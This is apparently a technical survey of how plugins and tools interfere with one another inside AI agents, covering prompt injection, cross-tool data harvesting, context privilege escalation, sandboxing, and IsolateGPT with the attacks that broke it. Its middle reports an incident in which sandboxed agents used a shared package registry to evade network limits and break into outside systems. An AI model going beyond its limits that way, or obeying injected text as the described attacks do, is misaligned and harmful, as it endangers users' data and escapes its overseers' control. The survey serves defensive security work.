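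Pirch and colleagues tested a similar route in OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which all mix trusted and untrusted data in one context. They used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B and ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to a clean state before every attack. They monitored the agent's actions from inside the operating system's kernel. One of their 16 attacks tests whether an untrusted resource can add commands to those the agent runs, and it succeeded against every agent except IronClaw. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show which defences can fail but give little indication of how often.

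Results can also expose one tool's data to another. MCP has no built-in sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier called a *handle*. The model passes the handle back in later calls. Under the specification, the handle is "a name, not a capability" for servers that require a login, and those servers should check the caller's authority on every call. If a server has no login, anyone who holds the handle can use it. In a shared context, the model could copy a handle from Larkcab into a request to Hexride, and Hexride could then use it on Larkcab's server.

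### Names and formats that draw in another tool

An attacker can also design a tool to provide something that another developer's tool needs. Li, Liao and Cui (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, call such attacks *cross-tool harvesting and polluting* (XTHP). One tool they targeted finds financial news and expects a company's stock-market symbol instead of its name. They added a malicious tool described as converting names into symbols. The model called the converter first, even though it could supply the correct symbols to the news tool without help.

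Many tools leave gaps like this. Some require input in an unusual format, so a tool that prepares or checks the format appears useful. Others return errors that a second tool could explain, or run database code that a second tool could check. An attacker can learn what input the victim tool expects from its public description, without access to its code.

If the malicious tool runs before its target, it can alter the target's input. In one run, the agent had to look up Netflix's share price, and the malicious tool changed the company to Nike. If the malicious tool runs after its target, the model passes it the target's output to check or reformat, and the tool can return a falsified version. One such tool raised the stock prices in the output by 10%.

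A tool can harvest data through its arguments. For example, a tool that supposedly checks a travel location can define an argument for the user's current address, which the model then fills in from the context. Similarly, Hexride could offer a fare checker with an argument for competing quotes, and the model might send it Larkcab's.

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to measure how many real tools are vulnerable to these attacks. For each target, Chord generates two malicious tools, one meant to run before it and one after, and tries each on five tasks. If a malicious tool hijacks the workflow in fewer than three of the five, Chord can rewrite that tool's description to include qualities that models tend to favour. It then tests harvesting and polluting separately. Chord and the agents under attack ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

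The researchers started with 281 tools from the public collections of LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. They got 66 of them running without paid accounts. The table shows for how many of these 66 tools an attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds.

| Attack | Malicious tool before target | Malicious tool after target | Either position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
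| Hijacking the workflow | 47 | 35 | 50 |
| Harvesting data | 45 | 31 | 48 |
| Polluting data | 35 | 25 | 45 |

The totals in the last column are just over 75%, 72% and 68% of the 66 tools. The paper's introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the hijackable tools, but the counts in its results are out of all 66. One success in five is a lenient standard, but the median success rate for hijacking was 100% in both frameworks when the malicious tool came first. The tests also assume that a developer has already installed the malicious tool.

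A tool can displace a competitor as well as attach itself to one. The researchers gave another model, Qwen2.5, a choice between Google Search and a malicious search tool whose description emphasised fast responses. It chose the malicious tool for all 30 queries. Llama 3.1 was less sensitive to such wording and tended to choose whichever tool came first in the list. Larkcab and Hexride would have a commercial reason to try to displace a competitor's tool.

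Li and colleagues also tested four defences on ten of the hijackable tools:

- *Tool filter* asks a model to remove tools that the user's request does not need.
- *Spotlighting* puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them.
- *Prompt-injection detector* uses a separately trained model to classify each result as safe or unsafe.
- *AirGap*, based on an earlier system called AirGapAgent, removes unnecessary data from tool arguments.

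With no defence, hijacking succeeded in 78% of attempts when the malicious tool ran first and 73% when it ran afterwards. With the defences, the rates ranged from 60% to 77% and from 57% to 79%, respectively. In six of eight comparisons, harvesting succeeded more often with a defence than without, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the models' output. Ten tools are too few to rank the defences reliably.

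A more basic reason for the weak results is that Spotlighting and the detector look for instructions in tool results, while an XTHP tool can return only plausible data. AirGap allows the model to share an address with a location checker because the address seems relevant to the task. The tool filter removed many malicious tools, but it sometimes removed the legitimate target too, and a tool with a more insistent description could get past it. The isolation system IsolateGPT asks the user to approve each exchange, but the user has the same difficulty recognising a harmful request.

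### Files that the harness loads

*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same research group, examines text that enters the context from files and other sources around the agent. It covers 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. When Claude Code accesses a file, for example, it also loads any instruction file in the same folder. It adds recent commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) to the system prompt when it starts in a code repository. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add lists of file names. A downloaded plugin can therefore put text into the context without running, and in some harnesses it can do so through a file name alone.

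Such text can also gain priority. Harnesses generally give tool results a low rank, but if the agent copies text from a result into one of its instruction files, the harness may load it next time with the rank of a user or system message. Li and colleagues call this *context privilege escalation*. They describe each source of text as a triple

*S* = (*s*, ρ, σ),

where *s* is the text, ρ is the role the harness gives it, and σ is its scope: a single session, a project, or everything the user does with the agent. If text moves from source *j* to source *k*, it gains rank when ρⱼ < ρₖ and reach when σⱼ < σₖ.

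The researchers built CORA to find these sources by using a language model to search a harness's code. Because that model can make mistakes, CORA then places a random string in each suspected source, runs the harness, and intercepts the harness's request to its own model to see whether the string arrives and in what role. CORA confirmed 282 sources across the 12 harnesses, and 183 entered with the system role, the highest rank.

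CORA listed 1,761 pairs of confirmed sources in which text could move from one source to another with a higher rank, a wider scope or both. For each pair, it first placed a harmless instruction in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it to the higher one. It then deleted the original, restarted the agent with an unrelated task, and checked whether the agent loaded and followed the copy. With GPT-5.4 mini, the copied instruction was in the context for 1,284 pairs, and the agent followed it in 1,028. The larger GPT-5.5 did no better, with the copy in the context for 1,315 pairs and followed in 1,034. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 31 of its 51 pairs.

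Each test began with the instruction already in the lower source, so these counts measure how readily text spreads after it arrives, not how easily an attacker could put it there. A skilled attacker might also do better than CORA's simple template. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions with mitigations, so some of the paths may no longer work.

Files can also cause skills to replace or hide one another. If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw keeps the one it finds last and Goose keeps the one it finds first. An empty skills folder in a high-priority location stops Kimi CLI from loading any skills in lower-priority folders. In both cases, a legitimate skill can become unavailable without anyone deleting it.

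Tools can also affect each other outside the context, through shared files. Pirch and colleagues wrote a skill that tried to read another skill's private log. They also tested whether a tool call could write directly to the agent's long-term memory, which could poison later sessions. Both attacks succeeded on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Neither applied to IronClaw, which has fewer features.

Running a whole agent inside a sandbox protects the computer it runs on, but does little to protect one plugin from another. NemoClaw, which uses this design, stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's core files, settings and credentials. But all five attacks across the boundaries between skills, users and sessions succeeded, because both sides of those boundaries were inside the same sandbox.

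In all four agents, the lack of separation also let one user obtain data from another user's session. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with other models, most attacks still worked, but the cross-user attack did not succeed with GPT-5.5 within their token budget. A better model may thus make an attack harder even if the agent still doesn't separate users' sessions.

### Conflict between honest tools

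Tools can also interfere with one another when every developer is honest. Microsoft uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that work well separately make the agent less effective when installed together. Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task. The system can already work with GitHub through a web browser and a command line, so adding a GitHub server gives it a third way. Switching to another branch (a separate line of development) in the browser does not switch it on the command line, so the agents can end up with conflicting information about which version they are editing.

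A simpler problem is that tools can share a name. Microsoft's survey found name collisions between 775 tools, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". These servers were spread across two public catalogues, so the survey measures potential conflicts, not how often users encounter them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. Under the MCP specification, clients should tell duplicates apart, for example by adding a prefix, but they should not use the server's declared name as the prefix because two servers can declare the same one. Claude Code adds prefixes, while OpenAI's toolkit for building agents reports an error.

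*MCP Tool-Name Collisions* (Imoto, 2026) describes connecting eight MCP servers to a single Claude agent. The agent started without an error and registered the tools without a warning, and Imoto used it for six days before noticing a problem. This is one developer's account, with no attacker and no reported theft, but it illustrates that accidental interference can last because each call can look reasonable by itself. Imoto also points out that adding a prefix to tool names keeps them distinct but doesn't determine which tool the user intended.

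A large result from one tool can leave no room in the shared context for output from the others. Microsoft's researchers successfully called 1,312 tools and found a median result of 98 tokens, but sixteen tools returned more than 128,000. One returned an average of 557,766, more than the 400,000 that GPT-5 can accept. MCP sets no limit on result size, so a harness has to shorten or reject such results itself.

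Errors can also mislead the model. MCP has a flag that servers can set when a call fails, but many servers return the error message as ordinary text. Of 5,983 results without the flag, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as describing errors. The survey didn't measure how many user tasks failed as a result, and newer models may recover more easily. Still, a policy that checks only for malicious tools would miss all of these problems.

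The following table lists the routes, with an example of each kind of damage.

| Route | Does the interfering tool have to run? | Property broken | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | No | Integrity and confidentiality | An adding tool's description redirects the user's email to an attacker |
| Tool result | Yes, though its text may come from a third party | Integrity and confidentiality | A public file leads an assistant to extract data from private repositories |
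| Argument description | Yes | Confidentiality | A location checker asks for the user's current address |
| Name or format that invites a call | Yes | Integrity | A data checker raises stock prices by 10% |
| Description that attracts the model | No, the model only has to prefer it | Availability | A malicious search tool displaces Google Search |
| Instruction file or file name | No | Integrity | Text in a downloaded folder enters the context when the agent opens it |
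| Order in which skills load | No | Availability | An empty folder stops the harness from loading legitimate skills |
| Shared log | Yes | Confidentiality | One skill reads another's private log |
| Name collision | No | Integrity | The agent sends a search to the wrong server |
| Oversized result | Yes | Availability | A single result exceeds the model's entire context limit |

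## Deciding what to separate, and confining the tools' code

Each part of FlexOS has a rough equivalent in an agent, but none matches exactly, usually because the model reads and writes text from several components at once.

| Part of FlexOS | Nearest equivalent in an agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Library | A tool or plugin | A plugin's code can run separately, but its description and results still enter the shared context |
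| Gate | The part of the harness that receives the model's request and runs the tool | The harness knows that the model made the request, but not whose text prompted it |
| Shared-data annotation | A rule about which files or values a tool may receive | The model can copy or reword a value, and the rule does not follow the copy |
| Isolation back end | A process, container or virtual machine around the tool's code | No such mechanism divides the context |
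| Trusted computing base | The operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the harness | The harness is often a large program with all the user's privileges, and the base also includes the model wherever the policy relies on its judgement |

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems more generally and reaches a similar result. System-call checks protect files, sockets and devices, so they cannot detect an agent writing false information to a file it has permission to change.

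### Where to draw the boundaries

A developer can separate plugins, data sources, tasks or users into compartments. Giving each plugin its own compartment is closest to FlexOS, and it suits Larkcab and Hexride because each company controls its own code and text. It helps less with the mail tool, which has one developer but returns messages from anyone. Compartments based on data sources would treat a stranger's message differently from a colleague's, even though the same tool fetched both.

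A compartment for each task limits permissions to what one request needs and disappears afterwards, but it requires a way to work out those needs. Compartments for each user matter when several people share an agent, because information can leak between them, as Pirch and colleagues found. A developer can combine these choices, for example by starting a new compartment for each user's task and separating the plugins within it.

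Permissions within a compartment can be broad or narrow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to limit them: which tools the model can see, whether the current step may call a tool, what the arguments may contain, how much of the result the model receives, and what authority a helper agent inherits. For the ride request, the drive tool could search but not write, each fare plugin could receive only two addresses and a time, and the mail tool could write only to the named colleague.

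Some tools share so much that separating them achieves little. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a file tool and a tool for Git, the version-control program. The user asks it to copy a settings file into a new project, and later to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a secret key, the two tools together publish it. The researchers saw this happen with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both tools need the project folder, so a boundary between them would have to let the file through. It makes more sense to keep them together, as with FlexOS's vfscore and ramfs, and put the boundary between the folder and the network.

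### Permissions that are dangerous together

When several tools share an agent, an attacker who can steer it gains the combined permissions of all of them, as Shen and colleagues point out. Two harmless tools can therefore make a dangerous pair. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

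- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

To steal data through injected text, an attacker needs an agent that can read untrusted input, reach private data and send it out. If a request needs all three abilities in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

During the ride request, the assistant has all three properties: it reads text written by outsiders (A), has access to private files (B), and sends messages (C). Having the user approve only the final email would not remove C, because a request to Hexride is also external communication and could carry private data. To run with only A and B, the harness would have to get approval for the fare requests too, or restrict them to fixed fields. For only A and C, the user could type in the hotel's address, and the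 assistant could fetch the fares in a new session that can send mail but cannot read the mailbox or the drive. Running with only B and C would mean giving up the fare plugins.

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The ride request needs the opposite order, because the assistant has to read the booking before asking for a fare.

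The rule targets only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It does not cover false information in the agent's answer, so Larkcab's text could still make the model misreport Hexride's price in a session that follows the rule.

Bans on combinations of permissions can also block ordinary work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested them on 600 tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. One ban removed web requests from any agent that could read the database, and another removed them from any agent that could read uploaded files, with exceptions where company policy allowed the combination. When Noyan applied the bans to all the permissions a department might need, they blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security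 and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the banned pair. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after an agent has used the other, which should avoid nearly all these refusals, but has not tested this.

### Limiting which sites an agent can use

Web browsers already separate data by source. Under the *same-origin policy*, a page from one origin (protocol, host name and port) cannot read a page from another unless the other allows it. A browser agent can bypass this separation by reading one page and typing what it found into a page from another origin.

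*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes *Agent Origin Sets*, which restore part of the separation. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant sites into *read-only* origins, which the agent can read, and *read-writable* origins, where it can also click and type. Chrome can withhold from the model any content that comes from other origins, such as an advertisement embedded in a page.

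The planner, the model that chooses the next action, can propose a new origin but cannot add it. A second model, shielded from web content, decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the planner writes unless it is a known public one, because an address can carry private data. Chrome similarly divides calls to non-web tools into reads and writes.

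If the assistant's tools were all websites, the drive would be read-only. The mail site would be read-writable, and so would both fare sites, since the agent has to enter an address to get a quote. The agent could not access the user's bank. But data from any readable site can go to any writable one, so Hexride could still receive Larkcab's quote. Origin sets protect sites outside the task much better than they protect the task's own sites from one another.

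Chrome's first version tracks only the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026) tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, the attacker embeds a page from another site in a malicious page and injects text instructing the agent to enter the embedded content into the attacker's form. They completed the attack on ChatGPT Atlas. Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for the attack, so the separation between sites depended on how well the agent resisted prompt injection. The researchers did not complete an attack on Chrome, and these products may have changed since.

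### Who writes the policy

A policy written by the developer is predictable, and the developer can test it before anyone uses the agent. But agents have no fixed purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts them with Android apps, whose developers can list the permissions in advance because each app does a known set of jobs. A fixed policy that covers every possible request to an agent will be too broad for most requests. Agents also tend to use the extra permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether they choose a more powerful tool than a task needs. Six of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026).

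Users know what they want, but they may not express it as rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. It took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to allow or deny every action and blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. A second group decided only the actions that a model referred to them and blocked about 54%. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked about 40%.

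The people who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Approval was also frequent outside this experiment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that clicking "Always Allow" gradually widens an agent's permissions, and that MCP defines no way to revoke them.

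A model can derive a narrower policy from each request. Noyan combined a fixed maximum for each department with a small language model that predicts which permissions a task needs. The system grants a permission only if both allow it. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the 15 weights add up to 31, so

risk removed = (total weight of the permissions withheld) / 31.

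Over 100 test tasks, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk by this measure, and adding the model raised the figure to 84.4%. But the score also rises when the system withholds permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of the 100 tasks, 23% lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10%.

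An attacker who can change the task description can also make the model grant too much access. The harness can reduce this risk by deriving the policy from the user's request before any text from tools enters the context, but then the policy can't adapt to what the agent discovers.

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools into categories so that a user's rules can be applied to them. When a rule banned a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. The model relied on descriptions from the tools' own servers, and Yan did not test deceptive descriptions. *Environment Steering* (2026) used model-written policies that had been checked by hand, but still acknowledged that some might be too strict and others too loose. A program can apply such a policy consistently without correcting its mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore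 recommends that models only help to interpret a policy, which should stay explicit so that people can test and audit it.

For the assistant, I would be wrong to rely on any one of these parties, so the policy should combine them.

The developer can set an upper limit on permissions, a model can narrow it for each request, and the user can confirm a few important actions, such as sending the email. A mistake by the model may then block legitimate work, but it cannot grant anything the developer ruled out.

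### Running each tool's code separately

Confining a tool's code is ordinary systems work. The harness starts each tool in its own process, container or virtual machine (VM), gives it only the files and network addresses it needs, and keeps credentials outside that environment.

Anthropic confines code differently in each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and uses the operating system's sandbox, which lets commands read files but restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a VM that can reach only the folders the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder.

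Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the VM a limited token for each session. In an internal test of Claude Code, a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a filter for injected text had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox would have stopped the theft if it had hidden the credentials file or blocked the connection to the attacker's server.

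Allowing a network address can permit more than the developer intended. Cowork's VM has to contact Anthropic's servers, and an outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key, which Claude used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload. The key was valid, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the VM's own session token.

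Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the plugins that run on the user's computer, out of the VM. They had been hard to audit there, VM updates could break them, and some needed local programs such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the VM doesn't protect against a malicious plugin's code.

Adam and colleagues propose putting sandboxes inside each tool. The tool's developer wraps every file and network operation in a small sandbox, and the harness sends a new policy with each call. A separate program analyses the tool's source code to check that no operations were missed. The researchers replayed three recorded scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. One fixed sandbox around the whole tool server made the right decision in three of the six cases, no better than no protection. It blocked a settings change that the user wanted and let a secret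 key reach GitHub. The per-call sandboxes made the right decision in all six. The test was small and the policies were supplied in advance. The tools were also written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than the Python or JavaScript that many tools use.

Separate sandboxes can also fail if they share a service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, in which agents in separate sandboxes shared a package registry, a store of software libraries. The agents used the registry to communicate and to get around network restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the registry stored data from several agents and made internet requests on their behalf.

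### Faults in the harness

A sandbox helps only if the harness uses it correctly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in agents such as OpenClaw, the code that builds prompts, loads skills, writes memories and checks permissions all runs with the user's full privileges. There is no internal boundary to contain a fault in any of these parts.

The researchers collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw's source code, disclosed between late January and mid-May 2026. The largest group, 77 flaws, involved bypassing authorisation. Another 31 let file paths lead outside the permitted folder, and 30 allowed command injection. Two standard code scanners found only 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 flaws reserved for testing. Adding rules designed for agents raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. These counts are generous, because any warning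 in a file that the repair changed counted as a detection. When the researchers checked 50 warnings on current code, only 6 were genuine.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much protection comes from checks in the harness and how much from the sandbox. In Jing's system, one component proposes an action, a second approves or refuses it under fixed rules, a third executes it, and a fourth reviews the log. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file the system checked. The main test used 117 attempts to get a dangerous command past the rules, for example by writing a forbidden file path in a different form.

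| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All checks, without the operating-system sandbox | 30.8% |
| All checks, with the sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The operating system checks which file a command reaches, however the command writes the path, so the sandbox catches attacks that the rules miss.

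The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect, which is a similar rate. The model had predicted none of those five. Three deleted files inside the workspace, and another deleted a file on a different disk volume, where the sandbox did not restrict deletion. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), because its rules allowed folders that the sandbox did not. All the tests ran on one Windows computer. They began after the agent had proposed an action, so they do not measure how easily a plugin's text could lead the agent to propose it.

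### What a sandbox lets through

Even a perfect sandbox around Hexride's code has to let the code's reply reach the model. A prompt injection in a well-formed reply breaks no system-call rule, as Zou and colleagues point out, so the sandbox will not block it. If the model then mails the private booking to Hexride, the mail tool's sandbox will allow that too. For this reason, Anthropic checks tool results before they enter the model's context. It warns that after such an attack the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

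## Giving each plugin its own model context

A developer can run a separate model instance for each plugin, so that the plugin's description and results enter only that instance's context. This is meant to keep one plugin's reply, such as Hexride's, from changing what the model does with another's, such as Larkcab's. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an assistant built this way. Coding agents now do something similar when they hand part of a job to a sub-agent, though mostly for a reason other than isolating plugins.

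### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT has a central *hub* and one *spoke* for each plugin. They run as separate operating-system processes, and a plugin can send network requests only to its own domain.

The hub has three parts. The *operator* is ordinary code that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It receives the user's request, starts the spokes and carries every message between them. The *planner* is a language model that uses the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available plugins to identify which plugins the task needs and whether any of them depends on another's output. The *memory* records the user's conversations across all plugins and supplies data that a plugin needs but lacks.

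Each spoke has its own plugin, operator, memory and model instance. The spoke's model plans how to use the plugin and calls it. Its context contains the plugin's description and any data the user has agreed to share, but no other plugin's description.

Both operators are ordinary code because they handle text from untrusted plugins. An instruction hidden in that text might change a model's next step, but it cannot change the steps of a fixed program.

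Some tasks need two plugins to work together, so IsolateGPT has a message protocol for spokes:

1. The spoke's model decides which function it needs from elsewhere, and its operator asks the hub for that function.
2. The hub finds a plugin that offers it and replies with the format for requests, the format for responses and a temporary identifier for the other spoke.
3. The first spoke's model writes the request, and its operator sends it to the hub.
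4. The hub passes the request to the second spoke, whose operator checks the format before the model there reads it.
5. The response returns through the hub, with the same check at the other end.

A spoke never receives the identity of the plugin that answered its request. It has access to a list of functions that plugins might offer, but the list includes functions from plugins the user has not installed, so it does not reveal to a malicious plugin which ones are installed.

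The protocol is a gate, and it is stricter than FlexOS's in one respect. IsolateGPT's operators drop malformed messages, whereas FlexOS's gate does not check whether arguments make sense. The operators could also check a date or a whole number automatically. Free text is harder to check because an instruction to a model is also valid text. Wu and colleagues know of no reliable automatic filter for it, so the user has to screen free-text messages.

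### Two fares in separate contexts

In one of the researchers' tests, which closely resembles the ride request, the user wants the cheaper of two fares from plugins called Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride contains an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. For comparison, the researchers built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but puts all plugins in one context. VanillaGPT followed the instruction and reported the inflated fare.

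In IsolateGPT, the planner selected both plugins and found that neither needed the other's output, so the hub did not let them communicate. Instead it started a *vanilla spoke*, which has a model but no plugin, to request a fare from each plugin through the protocol and compare the two. Quick Ride's instruction entered only the context of Quick Ride's own model, which had no access to Metro Hail's fare, so both fares arrived unchanged.

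In another test, a malicious email contained instructions for the assistant to find a sensitive document on the user's cloud drive, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. VanillaGPT did all of this. In IsolateGPT, the mail plugin's spoke needed the user's permission to access the drive.

Separate contexts also helped when no plugin was malicious. In one test, a user told a medical plugin about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel plugin to book a flight. VanillaGPT included the surgery in the booking because the travel plugin had asked for "personal user information" without saying which. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing data, and after the user refused, the travel plugin requested the missing details. In the last test, a plugin for writing fiction told the model to be imaginative, and a plugin for diagnosing symptoms told it to be factual. When the user reported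 fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT's answer was partly a story, while IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis plugin.

### What the tests measured

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public prompt-injection benchmark, and added 544 that try to steal data from the assistant's own memory. Both assistants ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The first two columns of results below come from the paper's data, grouped as in the conference slides by Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025).

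| Attacker's aim | Attacks | Succeeded against VanillaGPT | Led to a permission dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Control another plugin | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another plugin's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Most attacks failed even against VanillaGPT, because GPT-4 often recognised the injected instruction. The figures for the assistant's memory are low partly because the benchmark's prompts refer to the requested data by names that may not match those in the memory.

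The last column is not a success rate, because users can still block these attacks. To do harm beyond its own spoke, a compromised model has to ask the hub for data or for another plugin's help, which brings up a dialog where the user can approve or refuse the request. The hub adds a warning if the request does not fit the plan it made at the start, and all the dialogs in this test carried one. The slides therefore give the attacks' success rate against IsolateGPT as a range, such as 0% to 15.2% for stealing another plugin's data. The evaluation assumes that users refuse every request with a warning, which gives 0%, while the upper figure applies if they approve them all. The researchers did not test how real users would respond.

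IsolateGPT did ordinary tasks as well as VanillaGPT. On 103 benchmark queries, both correctly answered all of those that needed one plugin or several independent ones, and 95% of those that needed plugins to collaborate. On queries without plugins, their similarity scores were 0.70 and 0.71. The tasks were fairly artificial, though. In one benchmark, the assistant types a word using 26 plugins that each type a single letter.

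The extra time was under 30% for 75.73% of the queries, but the average depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Queries | VanillaGPT, seconds | IsolateGPT, seconds | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No plugins | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One plugin | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| Plugins that collaborate | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |
| Several independent plugins | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |

For the slowest tenth of queries, IsolateGPT added at least 1.24 times the time VanillaGPT needed for the whole task. As with FlexOS, the slowdown depends on how often the program crosses a boundary, but each crossing in IsolateGPT can involve a language model making a new plan. Planning and fetching from memory inside the spokes caused most of the delay. Every spoke started from nothing in these tests, so an assistant that kept its spokes running would be faster. A real user would also need time to read the permission dialogs,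 which the test approved automatically. On the tenth of the queries used to compare cost, IsolateGPT was 1.85 times as expensive as VanillaGPT.

### Three attacks on the shared parts

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) tried three attacks on IsolateGPT, using the same kind of fare comparison. All three worked, even though the plugins' own contexts stayed separate.

- *Execution flow disruption.* The malicious plugin returns a message saying that all fare plugins are compromised and used for illegal activity. The model that receives this result stops before running the honest plugin. The user gets a vague report of a technical problem and no fare at all.
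- *Execution manager hijack.* QuickRide's reply contains an instruction to report a normal fare for QuickRide and an inflated one for MetroHail. QuickRide's spoke repeats it word for word, and the model that combines the results follows it.
- *Planner manipulation.* QuickRide's description tells the planner to leave MetroHail out of any fare comparison. The planner complies, and the user sees only QuickRide's price, with no sign that another was available.

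The second attack succeeds where Quick Ride's $10 instruction failed in Wu and colleagues' test. In that test, the instruction could affect only its own spoke. In the second attack, the spoke returns the instruction as part of its result, which enters a context that also contains MetroHail's fare.

The two papers describe that context differently. Li and colleagues say the hub contains an "execution manager" with its own model, which reads each result and chooses the next plugin. Wu and colleagues describe the hub's operator as ordinary code and say the vanilla spoke makes the comparison. In both accounts, a model has to read the output of both plugins to compare them.

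IsolateGPT therefore replaces the one shared context with two smaller ones, the planner's, which contains every plugin's description, and the comparing model's, which contains every result. If Hexride changes its description or its reply, the assistant may report a different price for Larkcab, so the design fails the noninterference test. The smaller contexts still limit the damage. In Li and colleagues' account, only plugins on the planner's list may run, so a hijacked fare comparison could misreport prices but could not open the user's files. The full ride request is less protected because its list would also include the drive and the mail tool.

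Wu and colleagues assume that the model and the computer it runs on are not malicious, and they exclude attacks that stay within one plugin, such as an email that misleads the mail plugin about other emails. They also assume that someone reviews plugins' functions before an app store lists them, and they treat the descriptions that the planner reads as vetted. Planner manipulation breaks that assumption, so it is arguably outside their scope. But the attacker in their threat model can also trick users into installing a plugin from outside the store, which nobody would have reviewed.

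The other two attacks are harder to exclude. Wu and colleagues set out to stop malicious content from spreading beyond the plugin it came from, and their example is ride plugins that manipulate each other's fares. Their remaining defense is to have users screen the messages between spokes. A user who read QuickRide's reply might well notice that it was an instruction rather than a price.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the attacks but did not measure how often they work, and a newer model might ignore some of the injected text. Their own system, ACE, instead keeps plugin results out of models' contexts.

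### The user as part of the boundary

In IsolateGPT, users decide whether a plugin may receive data, contact another plugin or send data to its server. One exchange between spokes can require the user's consent three times: to request the function, to send the request and to return the response. Comparing two fares could therefore take six decisions, and more when each plugin sends the addresses to its company's server.

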